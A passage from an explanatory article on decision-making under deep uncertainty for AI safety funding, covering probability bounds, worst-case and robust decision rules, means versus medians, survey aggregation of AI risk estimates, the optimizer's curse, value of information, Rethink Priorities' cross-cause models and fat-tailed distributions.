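Probability boxes can also be used when the relationship between inputs is unknown. Ferson gives an example of two lognormal quantities whose product has a 6.5% chance of exceeding 14 if they are independent. If nothing is known about how they are related, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 25%.

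In the running example, the upper bound on the chance that R is below 1 can be found by hand. With V and C held at their medians, R can fall below 1 only if p is more than 6.35 times below its median or f is more than 5.35 times below its own, because 6.35 × 5.35 is 34. These events have chances of 9% and 27%, and the chance that at least one happens can't exceed their sum, so the chance that R is below 1 is at most about 37%. No other pair of factors that multiply to 34 gives a lower limit. The lower bound is close to zero, and the chance under independence is 13%.

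The weak point is the source of the bounds. Ferson and Kreinovich write in their report that direct assumption is probably the easiest way to get an input and the hardest to defend to others. An analyst who assumes that the median of f is between 0.001% and 0.1% is still guessing, though less precisely.

### Sets of probabilities

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes imprecise probability as a way to allow for partial ignorance or conflicting evidence by using a range of plausible distributions, called a credal set. The statistician Peter Walley explained the idea through betting. If a ticket were guaranteed to pay $1 in the event of an AI catastrophe, a person whose probabilities run from 0.1% to 10% would buy it for up to a tenth of a cent and sell it for 10 cents or more. At prices in between, they would do neither, and Walley didn't consider this irrational.

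A funder can't always decline both sides, so it needs a decision rule to use with the set. A common one is to judge each choice by its lowest expected value. Lashkari suggested this rule for Jones's model, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) discusses it for learning agents. If f is 0.01% and p is between 0.1% and 10%, the programme's expected benefit is between $340 million and $34 billion. The programme passes at every value in that range, so the funder doesn't have to settle on a value for p. If f can also range from 0.0001% to 1%, the expected benefit runs from $3.4 million to $3.4 trillion, and the programme fails at the lowest value.

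The worst-case rule is less cautious than it looks, because the answer depends on what the funder measures. An article in Lawfare recommends choosing the AI policy with the best worst case, and argues that this favours regulation. If the funder applies that advice to the total expected loss, including the catastrophe itself, the worst case is a p of 10% with the lowest f. In that case the programme averts $340 million of expected loss for $100 million, so the funder should pay for it. The same rule rejected the programme when applied to net benefit. If the funder looks at outcomes instead of expected values, the worst outcome is a catastrophe with or without the programme, and paying for the programme only adds $100 million to the loss.

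### Robust decision making

In robust decision making, analysts start with a plan and test it in many possible futures without assigning them probabilities. They find the conditions under which the plan fails and revise it to do better in those conditions. Planners have used this method mainly for infrastructure and the environment. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, a 2026 paper on AI companies' safety commitments, cites a 2025 application of it by Mangin and colleagues to British state support for nuclear programmes.

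A small version for the running example has nine futures, with V and C at their medians:

| | f = 0.0001% | f = 0.01% | f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1% | R = 0.034 | R = 3.4 | R = 340 |
| p = 1% | R = 0.34 | R = 34 | R = 3,400 |
| p = 10% | R = 3.4 | R = 340 | R = 34,000 |

The programme passes in seven of the nine futures, but the method gives the futures no probabilities, so this is not a seven in nine chance of success. The programme fails only when f is at its lowest and p is 1% or less, so a funder could release $10 million first and pay the rest only if AI companies showed signs of adopting the work. If they didn't, the funder would lose at most $10 million instead of up to $97 million.

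Many analysts also compare plans by regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best choice in a given future. The largest possible regret is $97 million from funding the whole programme and $3.4 trillion from refusing it. A funder who wants to keep the largest regret small would therefore fund it, but that result comes almost entirely from the most extreme cell in the table, which is included only because somebody judged an f of 1% plausible enough.

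### Replies to the sceptics

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that there is no alternative to rough probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. A funder who turns down the running example for lack of evidence still makes a choice. With V and C at their medians, it is the same choice they would make if they thought the programme lowered the chance of catastrophe by less than one in 34 million. The funder might have other reasons, such as a better use for the money. But if their only reason is that the numbers are unreliable, that objection applies equally to the number implied by refusing.

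Price compares AI with the space shuttle. NASA's managers told investigators that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. The engineers' rough figure was worth having even though there were no large trials. Price admits that it was much clearer who the experts were in that case, since the engineers who warned against the fatal *Challenger* launch had designed the part that failed.

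The sceptical essay recommends policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* similarly favours reducing uncertainty and building resilience. This approach works when a programme has benefits besides preventing a catastrophe. If the running example also prevented $120 million of ordinary software failures, its ratio would be at least 1.2 however small p and f were. But for work that is useful only against a catastrophe, requiring a benefit at negligible risk has the same effect as setting p to zero. One reader of the essay replied that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. The same reader asked what justified the essay's confident claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, given its scepticism about how much anyone can know.

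Wide bounds also make it hard to choose between programmes. Suppose a second programme, B, has the same cost and a median f of 0.1%, ten times that of the first. Endpoint arithmetic gives ranges of 0.011 to 100,000 for the first and 0.11 to 1 million for B, which overlap almost completely. Comparing the two directly helps a little because p and V are the same for both and cancel. But if each f could be off by a factor of 100 either way, B could still be anywhere from 1,000 times worse to 100,000 times better. With independent lognormal distributions for the two values of f, B has a 72% chance of being the better programme. That number depends on assumptions the sceptics reject, but it gives a funder who can afford only one programme a reason to choose B, which the bounds alone do not.

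## Which summary of the result should guide spending

A funder who accepts every distribution in the running example still has to turn the results into a decision. R has a median of 34 and a mean of about 5,100, with a 13% chance of falling below 1 and a 10% chance of exceeding 2,000. A donor who values all lives equally, wherever people live, would require a ratio of at least 2,000, the point at which the programme would save as many lives as GiveWell's charities could with the same money. A government would fund the programme on either the median or the mean. The donor would refuse it on the median but fund it on the mean, despite a 90% chance that the charities would do more good.

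### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

R has a log variance of 10.04, so its mean is e^5.02, or about 151, times its median. R exceeds its mean only about 6% of the time.

Simulation isn't what produces the higher figure. When inputs are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means, so the average benefit takes one line:

mean p × mean f × mean V = 2.66% × 0.503% × $3.72 quadrillion ≈ $498 billion

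The single-estimate calculation gave a benefit of $3.4 billion because it used medians. Of the factor of 151, about 50 comes from f alone.

The best argument for the mean is that p × f is a probability, the chance that the programme prevents a catastrophe. Suppose a lottery ticket is equally likely to have a 1 in 10 chance of winning or no chance. A buyer who doesn't know which kind it is should treat it as having a 1 in 20 chance. Similarly, someone who accepts the distributions for p and f should put the programme's chance of preventing a catastrophe at 2.66% × 0.503%, or about 1 in 7,500, instead of one in a million. At that chance, the programme would avert about 46,000 American deaths on average, while the charities would save 20,000 people with the same money.

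The problem with using the mean is that it rises with the analyst's uncertainty. If the errors in the three guesses behind f are independent, its interval extends by a factor of 14 either way instead of 100, and the mean of R falls from 5,100 to under 400, while the median stays at 34. A donor who uses the mean is therefore making a decision that depends on how wide an interval the analyst put around a guess.

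It may be unclear which summary a published best guess represents. In the discussion of Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, a charity fund launched in 2026, a staff member described using another organisation's estimate that a campaign against cages helped 11 hens per dollar, with a range of 2 to 44. A lognormal distribution over that range had a mean of 14 and a median of √(2 × 44), or about 9.4. The best guess of 11 matches neither, and the staff member wasn't sure which one it was meant to be. Confusing the two makes little difference with a range this narrow, but for f it would change the estimate by a factor of 50.

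### "Dissolving AI Risk"

An essay from 2022 shows how much the choice of summary can change an estimate of p. Froolow's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that put the chance of catastrophe at 15% once advanced AI exists. Froolow, a health economist, surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree. The questions followed Carlsmith's six-step model, with each step conditional on the earlier ones:

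| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use advanced AI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI gets inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity, permanently | 57.0% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

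Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%. When the survey asked for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%.

Froolow then added uncertainty with a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used in 2018 to study why nobody has detected alien civilisations. The computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together, repeating this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%, and about half were below 3%.

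The results bunch near zero because a high answer can't offset a low one. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of them is 10% instead, the product is 0.8%, and raising another to 100% brings it back to only 1.3%. In about 5% of the draws, though, the risk was 50% or more.

This result doesn't support Froolow's conclusion that people concerned with AI risk were systematically overestimating it. The ordinary mean of the 5,000 draws was 9.65%, and because the computer drew each step independently, this must be close to the product of the ordinary means of the answers for each step. Propagating the uncertainty changed the median and the shape of the distribution, but not the expected risk.

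The starting figure of 18.7% was higher only because the averages in the table are geometric means of odds rather than ordinary means. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. To calculate each average, an analyst takes the mean of the logarithms of the odds and converts it back to a probability. The fall from 18.7% to 9.65% therefore comes from averaging the answers differently, and the fall from 9.65% to 1.6% comes from averaging the results differently.

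Half the draws were below 3%, which is still informative about the shape of the survey's answers if it makes sense to combine one person's answer to the first step with another's answer to the second. But the survey is small and old. The AI Impacts survey from December 2024 included far more researchers, and its median of 10% and mean of 18.3% are well above 1.6%.

### The dispute over geometric and arithmetic means

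Readers of the essay argued about whether 1.6% could be anyone's probability of catastrophe. One of them imagined a fair coin that decides whether a second coin lands heads 99% of the time or 1% of the time. Before either toss, the chance that the second coin lands heads is 50%. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is about 10% for heads and about 10% for tails, which adds up to about 20% instead of 100%.

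This objection did not apply, because the essay had averaged odds. The geometric mean of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 is even odds, or 50%, which is right. The reader then offered a case where averaging odds fails too. Suppose the chance of winning a bet is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability, and the bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The ordinary mean is 25%, so on average the bet earns 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of about 9%, which implies an average loss of about $11, so anyone who relied on it would turn down a good bet.

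Another reader made the point with the essay's own results, which included a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%. That alone implies an overall risk of at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%, which is more than 1.6%.

The author defended the geometric mean of odds as a sensible default for pooling forecasts, and argued that a survey is a collection of forecasts. In support, one commenter cited a researcher who had found that the geometric mean of odds beat both the ordinary mean and the median in two large tests on real forecasts. But the same researcher recommends the ordinary mean of probabilities when the forecasts come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and the author described the essay's 5,000 draws as possible worlds, only one of which can be real.

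When pressed, the author said there might be no principled reason to prefer either average, and that both were summaries of the full distribution, which was the real subject of the essay. The reader with the coins proposed a compromise that seems right, because pooling opinions and acting on a distribution are different tasks and can need different averages. An analyst can use the geometric mean to pool different experts' estimates for each step, propagate the uncertainty, and then use the ordinary mean of the results to decide what to bet on.

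The geometric mean also depends heavily on a few low answers. When the author removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. A summary that changes this much when a fifth of the data is removed is a poor guide to how worried a funder should be.

In the running example, with the other inputs at their medians, R is 54 when p is 1.6% and 330 when p is 9.65%. Both values of R are above 1 and below 2,000, so neither the government nor the donor would change its decision. Froolow similarly wrote that most work on AI risk that was cost-effective before the essay would still be cost-effective after it.

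### Net benefit and acceptability curves

Averaging benefit-cost ratios can also make a programme look worthwhile when its expected costs exceed its expected benefits. Suppose a programme has a benefit of $120 million and costs either $50 million or $200 million, with equal probability. Its benefit-cost ratio is either 2.4 or 0.6, and the mean ratio is 1.5. But the average cost is $125 million, so the ratio of the means is 0.96 and the programme loses $5 million on average. The mean ratio is too high because it gives both cases equal weight, although the programme spends four times as much in the second.

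In the running example, the difference is small because the cost is the least uncertain input. Dividing the mean benefit of $498 billion by the mean cost of $103 million gives about 4,800, which is 6% below the mean of R.

Health economists have a worse version of this problem because they usually divide cost by effect. Their standard measure is the extra cost of a treatment per quality-adjusted life year, a year of life weighted by the patient's health. If the effect might be close to zero, the average of this ratio can be meaningless (see the section on Fieller's interval). The ratio's sign is also ambiguous. A treatment that saves $10,000 and adds a healthy year has a ratio of −$10,000, but so does one that costs $10,000 more and takes away a healthy year.

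Many health economists therefore switched to net benefit, which uses a fixed value for each healthy year:

net benefit = value per healthy year × extra healthy years − extra cost

If a healthy year is valued at $50,000, the first treatment has a net benefit of $60,000 and the second −$60,000. Net benefit has no denominator, so its mean depends only on the mean effect and the mean cost.

People disagree about what a healthy year is worth, so analysts often repeat the calculation for a range of values. For each value, they calculate the share of simulations in which the treatment has a positive net benefit. A graph of these shares against the value per healthy year is called a cost-effectiveness acceptability curve.

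The same approach works for R. Let k be the benefit-cost ratio that the money would achieve in its best alternative use. The net benefit of the programme is then its benefit minus k times its cost, and the chance that this is positive is the chance that R exceeds k:

| k, ratio of the best alternative | Chance that the programme is better | Mean net benefit over the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | $498 billion |
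| 34 | 50% | $495 billion |
| 340 | 23% | $463 billion |
| 2,000 | 10% | $292 billion |
| 4,800 | 6% | about zero |
| 10,000 | 4% | −$533 billion |

For any alternative with a ratio between 34 and about 4,800, the programme is probably the worse choice but has the higher mean net benefit. The middle column can't settle which to fund because it shows the probability of a mistake but not its size. A funder who picks whichever option is more likely to be better is in effect using the median. That would be reasonable if mistakes in either direction were about equally harmful, but here the programme's rare gains over the alternative are far larger than its usual shortfall.

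The last column has the opposite weakness. It does not show that the case for the programme at a k of 2,000 depends on outcomes with a 10% chance, so an analyst who reports only the mean omits what a cautious funder would most want to know. An analyst can report both columns with no extra work.

### The optimizer's curse

Funders usually compare many programmes and pick the one with the highest estimate. This makes the winner's estimate too high on average, even if the individual estimates are unbiased, because a programme is more likely to come first if its estimate happens to be too high. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

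Suppose ten programmes all have a true ratio of 34, and an analyst estimates each one with an independent error as large as the uncertainty in f. The highest of the ten errors stays below a given level half the time if each error has a 0.5^(1/10), or 93.3%, chance of staying below it. That level is 1.50 standard deviations above the median. With a log standard deviation of 2.80, the highest estimate is therefore at least e^(1.50 × 2.80), or about 67, times the true ratio half the time. This makes the estimate about 2,300 or more, so a donor with a threshold of 2,000 would fund that programme, although its true ratio is 34, the same as the other nine.

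The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what is typical of similar programmes. If the logarithms of the true ratios follow a normal curve with variance τ², and the errors in the logarithms have variance s², the weight on the new estimate is

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The adjusted estimate is a weighted average of the original estimate and the typical value. The noisier the original estimate, the larger its error variance s² and the further it moves towards the typical value.

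To see the effect on the running example, treat the 34 as a noisy estimate whose error has a log variance of 10.04. Suppose the median programme of this kind has a ratio of 3.4 and 90% of programmes lie within a factor of 10 of that, which makes τ² 1.96. The weight on the estimate is 1.96 / 12.00, or 16%, and the new median is 3.4 × 10^0.16, or about 5. Other assumptions about similar programmes give different results:

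| Median of similar programmes | Factor either way | Median of R after shrinking | Mean of R after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinking | – | 34 | 5,100 |
| 3.4 | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| 3.4 | 100 | 9 | 84 |
| 34 | 100 | 34 | 310 |

Shrinking changes the mean far more than the median because it narrows the distribution as well as moving it. In the last row, the typical programme is exactly as good as the estimate, so the median doesn't move, but the mean falls by a factor of more than 16. In all three cases the mean is between 1 and 2,000, so the government would still fund the programme but the donor no longer would.

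These figures are only as reliable as the assumption about similar programmes. A health charity can compare a new estimate with measured results from earlier projects, but nobody has measured R for any AI safety programme, so the typical value would be another guess. If the distributions for p and f already reflect everything the analyst believes, including how often such estimates turn out too high, shrinking the estimate would correct it twice. The correction is for analysts who built those distributions from the details of the programme alone, which seems to be how most people would choose a value for f.

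### What more information would be worth

Froolow, who wrote the 2022 essay, answered one critic with an analogy about buying a house. An estate agent warns the buyer that houses in the area have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that the average is high because of one bad electrician. Houses wired by that electrician have a 50% chance of catching fire, and the others have a 1% chance. The buyer should find out who wired the house before paying for expensive insurance. Froolow recommended spending much more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk for the same reason.

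Decision analysts can estimate the dollar value of such knowledge. Information has value only if it might change a decision, so its value is the chance that it does, multiplied by the average saving when it does. In the running example, the government would fund the programme without further research. If it could learn the true value of R first, it would cancel the programme only if R was below 1, which has a 13% chance. Cancelling saves at most the $100 million cost, so perfect information is worth less than 0.13 × $100 million, or $13 million. The actual value is about $8 million, because a programme with a ratio just below 1 still returns most of its cost.

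That is a small sum given that the 90% interval for R runs from 0.19 to 6,200. It is small because nearly all of the interval lies above 1, and the government would make the same choice whether R were 30 or 3,000.

Learning only one input is worth even less. If the government learned only f, it would cancel the programme only if f were below about 0.0001%, the bottom of its 90% interval. The chance of that is 5%, so the information is worth less than $5 million. If it learned only p, it would cancel the programme only if p were below about 0.0005%. That has about a 1 in 27 million chance under the assumed distribution, so a perfect study of p is worth less than $4. Yet p accounts for a fifth of the variance in the logarithm of R, so an input's share of the variance is a poor guide to whether it is worth studying.

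With V and C at their medians, funding the programme averts about 46,000 deaths on average, so without more information the donor funds it. A donor who knew the true values of p and f would give the money to the charities instead about 90% of the time. Switching in those cases would save about 16,500 more lives on average, and saving that many through the charities would cost about $83 million. The government faces the same uncertainty about the programme, but the information is worth about ten times as much to the donor because it would usually reverse the donor's decision.

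The government's low figure also depends on the programme being unable to do harm. If the programme has the 10% chance of harm used in the section on simulation, its mean net benefit is still about $400 billion, so the government still funds it. But cancelling a harmful programme saves far more than the programme's cost. Since the harm averages $498 billion, knowing in advance whether it would occur is worth about $50 billion. A safety review that could reveal this before launch would therefore justify almost any realistic cost.

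All of these values are upper limits, because they assume perfect information and no real study could reveal f exactly. They also depend on the wide distribution for f and its mean. One reader of the 2022 essay noted that splitting a 10% risk into safer and more dangerous worlds changes nothing by itself, but it matters if somebody can find out which world is real or if the programme works better in some worlds than in others.

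### Rethink Priorities' 2026 model

A funder can use more than one summary. In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among eight charitable funds using a model that takes several attitudes to risk into account. The eight funds cover global health, animal welfare, nuclear weapons, biological risks and AI safety. The AI safety fund is the Frontier AI Fund, run by the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy.

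The model first simulates how much good each fund does per dollar. It divides the effects into six periods, from the next few years to more than 500 years away, and summarises each period under eight risk profiles, which are rules for reducing a distribution to one number. Each fund therefore gets 48 scores. In Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the risk-neutral profile uses the mean, while the risk-averse ones penalise a fund for a chance of achieving nothing or of doing harm.

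A separate setting accounts for distrust of the estimates. One version gives less and less weight to simulated results above the 97.5th percentile. This resembles shrinking, because it assumes that the most extreme results are most likely to be wrong. Rethink Priorities describes the cut-off as a judgement call and says a different one would have changed the results.

A few simple rules of this kind, applied to the running example, give very different scores:

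| Rule | Score for R | Above 1? | Above 2,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.19 | No | No |
| Median | 34 | Yes | No |
| Mean without the highest 2.5% of results | 600 | Yes | No |
| Mean of all results | 5,100 | Yes | Yes |

The third rule is harsher than the model's because it removes the highest results instead of reducing their weight. The programme ranks above the charities only under the plain mean.

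Rethink Priorities then applies 14 worldviews to the scores. Each is a set of positions on ethics, risk and the future, with a credence for how plausible Rethink Priorities finds it. Some worldviews count animals heavily, and others give little weight to distant effects. Rethink Priorities staff told readers that five of the 14, which together hold 30% of the credence, give no weight to anything more than 100 years away. This matters for AI safety because most of the estimated value of preventing extinction lies in the far future. Any meaningful weight on the period beyond 500 years gives such work an enormous score.

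No accepted method exists for combining worldviews that disagree, so the model averages the recommendations of six methods, down from as many as nine at launch. One method treats the worldviews as parties bargaining over the budget. The model assumes a total budget of $200 million, allocates it $2 million at a time, and lowers a fund's score as that fund receives more money.

Attitudes to risk seem to affect the allocation at least as much as some of the empirical inputs do. At launch, the model cut the value of work outside AI safety by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe or makes the work irrelevant. The figure came from informal conversations with several people and a staff member's own judgement. When a reader suggested that it was too low, the staff member replied that even a 90% cut would not move much more money to AI safety. Lowering the value of the alternatives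 doesn't make long shots acceptable to someone who is averse to them. Highly risk-averse people may even avoid some funds that work on catastrophic risks, because the work could make those risks worse.

The reader put the share for animal welfare at 46%. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed more than $700,000 according to the recommended split, much less than the budget the model assumes. Rethink Priorities says on the fund's home page that it is less confident in how it divides money among the funds for catastrophic risks than in the rest of the allocation, because that division depends on highly uncertain assumptions about how much of the danger comes from each source.

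## How much the tails decide

The donor funds the running example because the mean of R is 5,100, and most of that mean comes from a few extreme results. The highest 1% of values, those above about 54,000, supply 80% of it. Half of it comes from the very highest values, which occur about once in 1,300 draws. Nobody has evidence about results that rare, so the donor's decision depends on the part of the distribution that is hardest to check.

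### Normal, lognormal and power-law tails

Suppose three quantities all have a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of 10. One follows a normal curve and one is lognormal. The third follows a power law, in which the chance of exceeding x is

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α

Here m is the smallest possible value, and the exponent α sets how quickly the tail thins. If the median is 1 and the 95th percentile is 10, then m = 0.5 and α = 1.

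| | Normal | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of exceeding 10 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of exceeding 20 | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 62 | 1 in 40 |
| Chance of exceeding 100 | under 1 in 10^70 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Chance of exceeding 1,000 | practically zero | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| Mean | 1 | 2.7 | infinite |

The lognormal column describes p in the running example, in multiples of its median. An analyst who knew only the median and the 95th percentile could not tell which column was right.

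The power law has an infinite mean because its large values become rarer only as fast as they grow. Values between 100 and 1,000 are a tenth as likely as values between 10 and 100, but they are ten times larger. Each tenfold range therefore adds the same amount to the mean, about 1.15, and the ranges continue without limit. For the lognormal quantity, the range from 10 to 100 adds 1.00, the next adds 0.08 and the one after that adds 0.0005, so the mean is finite.

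A power law has a finite mean only if α is above 1, and the mean is then αm / (α − 1). Its variance is finite only if α is above 2, so when α is between 1 and 2, the usual formula for the standard error of a simulated mean does not work.

A lognormal quantity has a finite mean, however wide its interval. Economists disagree about whether to call its tail fat. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) applies the word to any tail that thins more slowly than an exponential curve, which includes the lognormal. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) notes that there is no accepted definition and describes another classification that uses the word for power laws. The share of the mean that comes from extreme values matters more than the label, and for a lognormal quantity that share depends on its spread.

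### Where the tail is

The four inputs of the running example are all lognormal, but only f has a tail that dominates its mean:

| Input | Share of its mean from its highest 1% of values |
|---|---|
| f, share of risk removed | 68% |
| p, chance of catastrophe | 18% |
| V, value of the loss avoided | 3% |
| C, cost | 2% |

V has a thin tail here because it counts only Americans alive today. With V and C at their medians, R can't exceed 34 million, since p and f can't exceed 100%. The true mean of R is therefore finite, whatever distributions p and f have.

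If V counts a long future, it can easily become the most uncertain input. Rethink Priorities assumed in its 2023 model that humanity would eventually settle space at a constant speed in every direction. The settled volume then grows with the cube of time, so the total number of life-years is proportional to

speed³ × duration⁴

Suppose the speed and the time until extinction are each uncertain by a factor of 10 either way. The speed then makes V uncertain by a factor of 1,000, and the time by a factor of 10,000. If they are independent, the combined factor is 10 to the power of √(3² + 4²), or 100,000 either way. V would then account for 83% of the variance in the logarithm of R, and V's mean would be more than 40 billion times its median. Better evidence about f would hardly narrow the interval for R.

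Readers of the 2023 model argued about how far such a tail extends. One valued humanity's survival at the equivalent of 10^70 happy lives. Another replied that people tend to give similar probabilities to 10^50 and 10^70 because they hesitate to assign extremely low probabilities to events they understand poorly. Under a power law with an exponent of 1, the probability density at 10^70 is 10^40 times lower than at 10^50.

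This is correct, but it doesn't make the larger value negligible. The tenfold range around 10^70 is 10^20 times wider than the one around 10^50, so its total probability is only 10^20 times lower. Its values are 10^20 times higher, so both ranges add the same amount to the mean. The example is a power law with an infinite mean. The same reader made the better point that if a distribution stops at an upper bound, the bound would be hard to justify and would largely determine the expected value.

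### What a cap does

The lognormal distribution for f gives it only a 1 in 2,000 chance of exceeding 100%, but those impossible values contribute 31% of its mean. Replacing every value above 100% with 100% lowers the mean of f by about a fifth rather than 31%, because each replaced value still counts as 100%. This cap hardly changes the 90% interval for R. The same cap lowers the mean of p by only 1%.

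The definition of f caps it at 100%, but a lower cap may be more realistic. It's hard to believe that a $100 million programme could remove the entire risk from AI, and an analyst might think that even a tenth is too much.

| Highest value allowed for f | Mean of f | 90% interval for R | Mean of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50% | 0.19 to 6,200 | 5,100 |
| 100% | 0.40% | 0.19 to 6,200 | 4,000 |
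| 10% | 0.25% | 0.19 to 6,100 | 2,600 |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.19 to 4,400 | 1,100 |

With a cap of about 4%, the mean of R falls to 2,000, the donor's threshold. The donor therefore has to decide whether the programme could remove more than about 4% of the risk if everything went well. That question is easier to discuss than a mean of 5,100, although answering it still takes judgement. The government would fund the programme under any of these caps.

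### How many draws the mean needs

The mean of R is the product of the means of its parts, so finding it doesn't require a simulation. But the running example is a useful test of how well a simulation would estimate the mean in a model without such a formula.

Without caps, the standard deviation of R is about 151 times its mean. Dividing by the square root of the number of draws gives the standard error as a share of the mean:

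| | No caps | p and f capped at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error with 150,000 draws | 39% | 6% |
| Standard error with 10 million draws | 5% | 0.7% |
| Draws needed for a standard error of 1% | 230 million | 5.4 million |

The caps lower the mean by about a fifth but cut the number of draws required by a factor of more than 40, because nearly all the noise comes from draws with impossible values. An analyst should therefore apply the caps before trying a larger simulation.

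Percentiles converge in far fewer draws than the mean. With 150,000 draws, the median of R is typically off by 1% and the 95th percentile by 1.7%, with or without the caps. Two runs can therefore produce almost identical 90% intervals but very different means.

The standard error calculated from a single run can also be far too small. Without caps, half of the variance of R comes from values that occur about once in 8 billion draws. A run of 150,000 draws will almost certainly contain none of them, so the standard deviation estimated from it will be too low. Repeating the simulation several times and comparing the means is a better check, though it can also miss very rare values.

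### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the noise by drawing more values from the part of the distribution that matters. The analyst makes high values of f more common than they should be and then gives each draw a weight to correct for this:

weight = true probability density / density used for drawing

In the running example, the analyst could draw f from a distribution with the same spread but a median of 1% instead of 0.01%. A draw of 0.01% would then count as 3.9 draws, because the new distribution produces such values less often than the original. A draw of 1% would count as 0.26 draws and a draw of 100% as 0.017. The average of the weighted results is still an unbiased estimate of the mean, but it uses thousands of high values of f instead of a few dozen. With p and f capped at 100%, the standard error for 150,000 draws falls from 6% to just under 1%.

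To use importance sampling, the analyst has to know which inputs produce the extreme results, which is easy for a product of four terms but hard for a large model with many branches. A poor choice of sampling distribution can give a few draws enormous weights and make the estimate noisier. The method also can't help if the true mean is infinite, and it doesn't test whether the model's input distributions are right.

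### Rethink Priorities' 2023 model

Sampling noise was a serious problem for Rethink Priorities in 2023. Its model used 150,000 draws, each of which randomly determined whether the project succeeded, failed or backfired. The default settings gave a large AI project a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it had an effect, it had a 70% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe and a 30% chance of raising it. So the project helped in about 1.9% of draws and did harm in about 0.8%. Even in those draws, the catastrophe might happen or not happen regardless of the project.

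When the model included a long future, the mean for work on existential risk switched between positive and negative from one run to the next. In a few draws, the work caused or prevented a catastrophe and the future population was vast, and these draws outweighed all the others. The mean settled only after billions of draws. Rethink Priorities thought such large variance left little ability to predict what any single project would achieve, though it did not conclude that the expected value was unknowable.

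Simulating whether the programme succeeds or fails adds noise even in the running example. With the caps in place, the programme has a 1 in 9,600 chance of preventing a catastrophe, so 150,000 draws would contain about 16 successes. The standard error would be 28% of the mean, compared with 6% if each draw recorded the expected benefit. An analyst who wants the mean should therefore calculate each draw's expected benefit by formula where possible.

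The default version of the model stopped after 1,000 years, with the population limited to what Earth could support. A reader thought 1,000 years was far too short for someone who values the long-term future and several times too long for someone who doesn't. The team described the limit as a compromise.

Much of the expected value came from rare combinations of extreme inputs, even for less speculative projects. Results too extreme to fit on the model's charts made up a large part of the mean. Rethink Priorities concluded that the limits people set on their uncertainty could matter a great deal, and warned that missing correlations might matter as much. *Causes and uncertainty*, its overview of the research series, says it is hard to have much confidence in any one estimate of the value of reducing existential risk.

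### The dismal theorem

So far, we have treated the spread of each input as known. In his work on climate change, Weitzman showed what can happen when an analyst has to learn the spread from limited data, a result he called the dismal theorem.

Like Jones's model, the argument assumes that an extra dollar matters more to poorer people. Let y be the growth in log consumption over about the next two centuries, after climate damage. The value of an extra unit of future consumption is proportional to e^(−ηy), where η measures aversion to risk and equals 2 in Jones's model.

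If y follows a normal curve with a known mean μ and standard deviation s, the average of this value is finite:

average of e^(−ηy) = e^(−ημ + η²s²/2)

Now suppose researchers don't know s and have to estimate it from n observations. A range of values for s remains possible, including some very large ones. Averaging over them turns the normal curve for y into a Student's t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has power-law tails. As y becomes very negative, its probability falls like a power of y, while e^(−ηy) grows exponentially. The growth eventually outpaces the fall, so the average of e^(−ηy) is infinite for any finite n.

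Weitzman made the average finite by assuming that consumption can't fall below a minimum level, which he linked to the value of a statistical life. With η at 2 and a life worth 100 times annual consumption per person, the minimum is about 1% of current consumption. If the survival of civilisation is instead worth, say, 1,000 times annual consumption per person, the minimum drops to 0.1%. By the theorem, the average grows without limit as this value rises. Any cap would make the average finite, but its size would depend on where the cap was set.

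The same problem affects f. Suppose the logarithm of f follows a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which is roughly what a handful of observations would justify. An analyst can scale it so that f has the same median and 90% interval as before:

| | Lognormal f | f with the fatter tail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% interval for f | 0.0001% to 1% | 0.0001% to 1% |
| Chance that f exceeds 100% before the cap | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 150 |
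| Mean of f without a cap | 0.50% | infinite |
| Mean of f capped at 100% | 0.40% | 1.1% |
| Mean of R with p and f capped at 100% | 4,000 | 11,000 |

Someone who chose the interval for f by judgement could not tell which column was right. The cap keeps the mean of R finite, but the mean still varies by a factor of almost three depending on the tail.

### Nordhaus's reply

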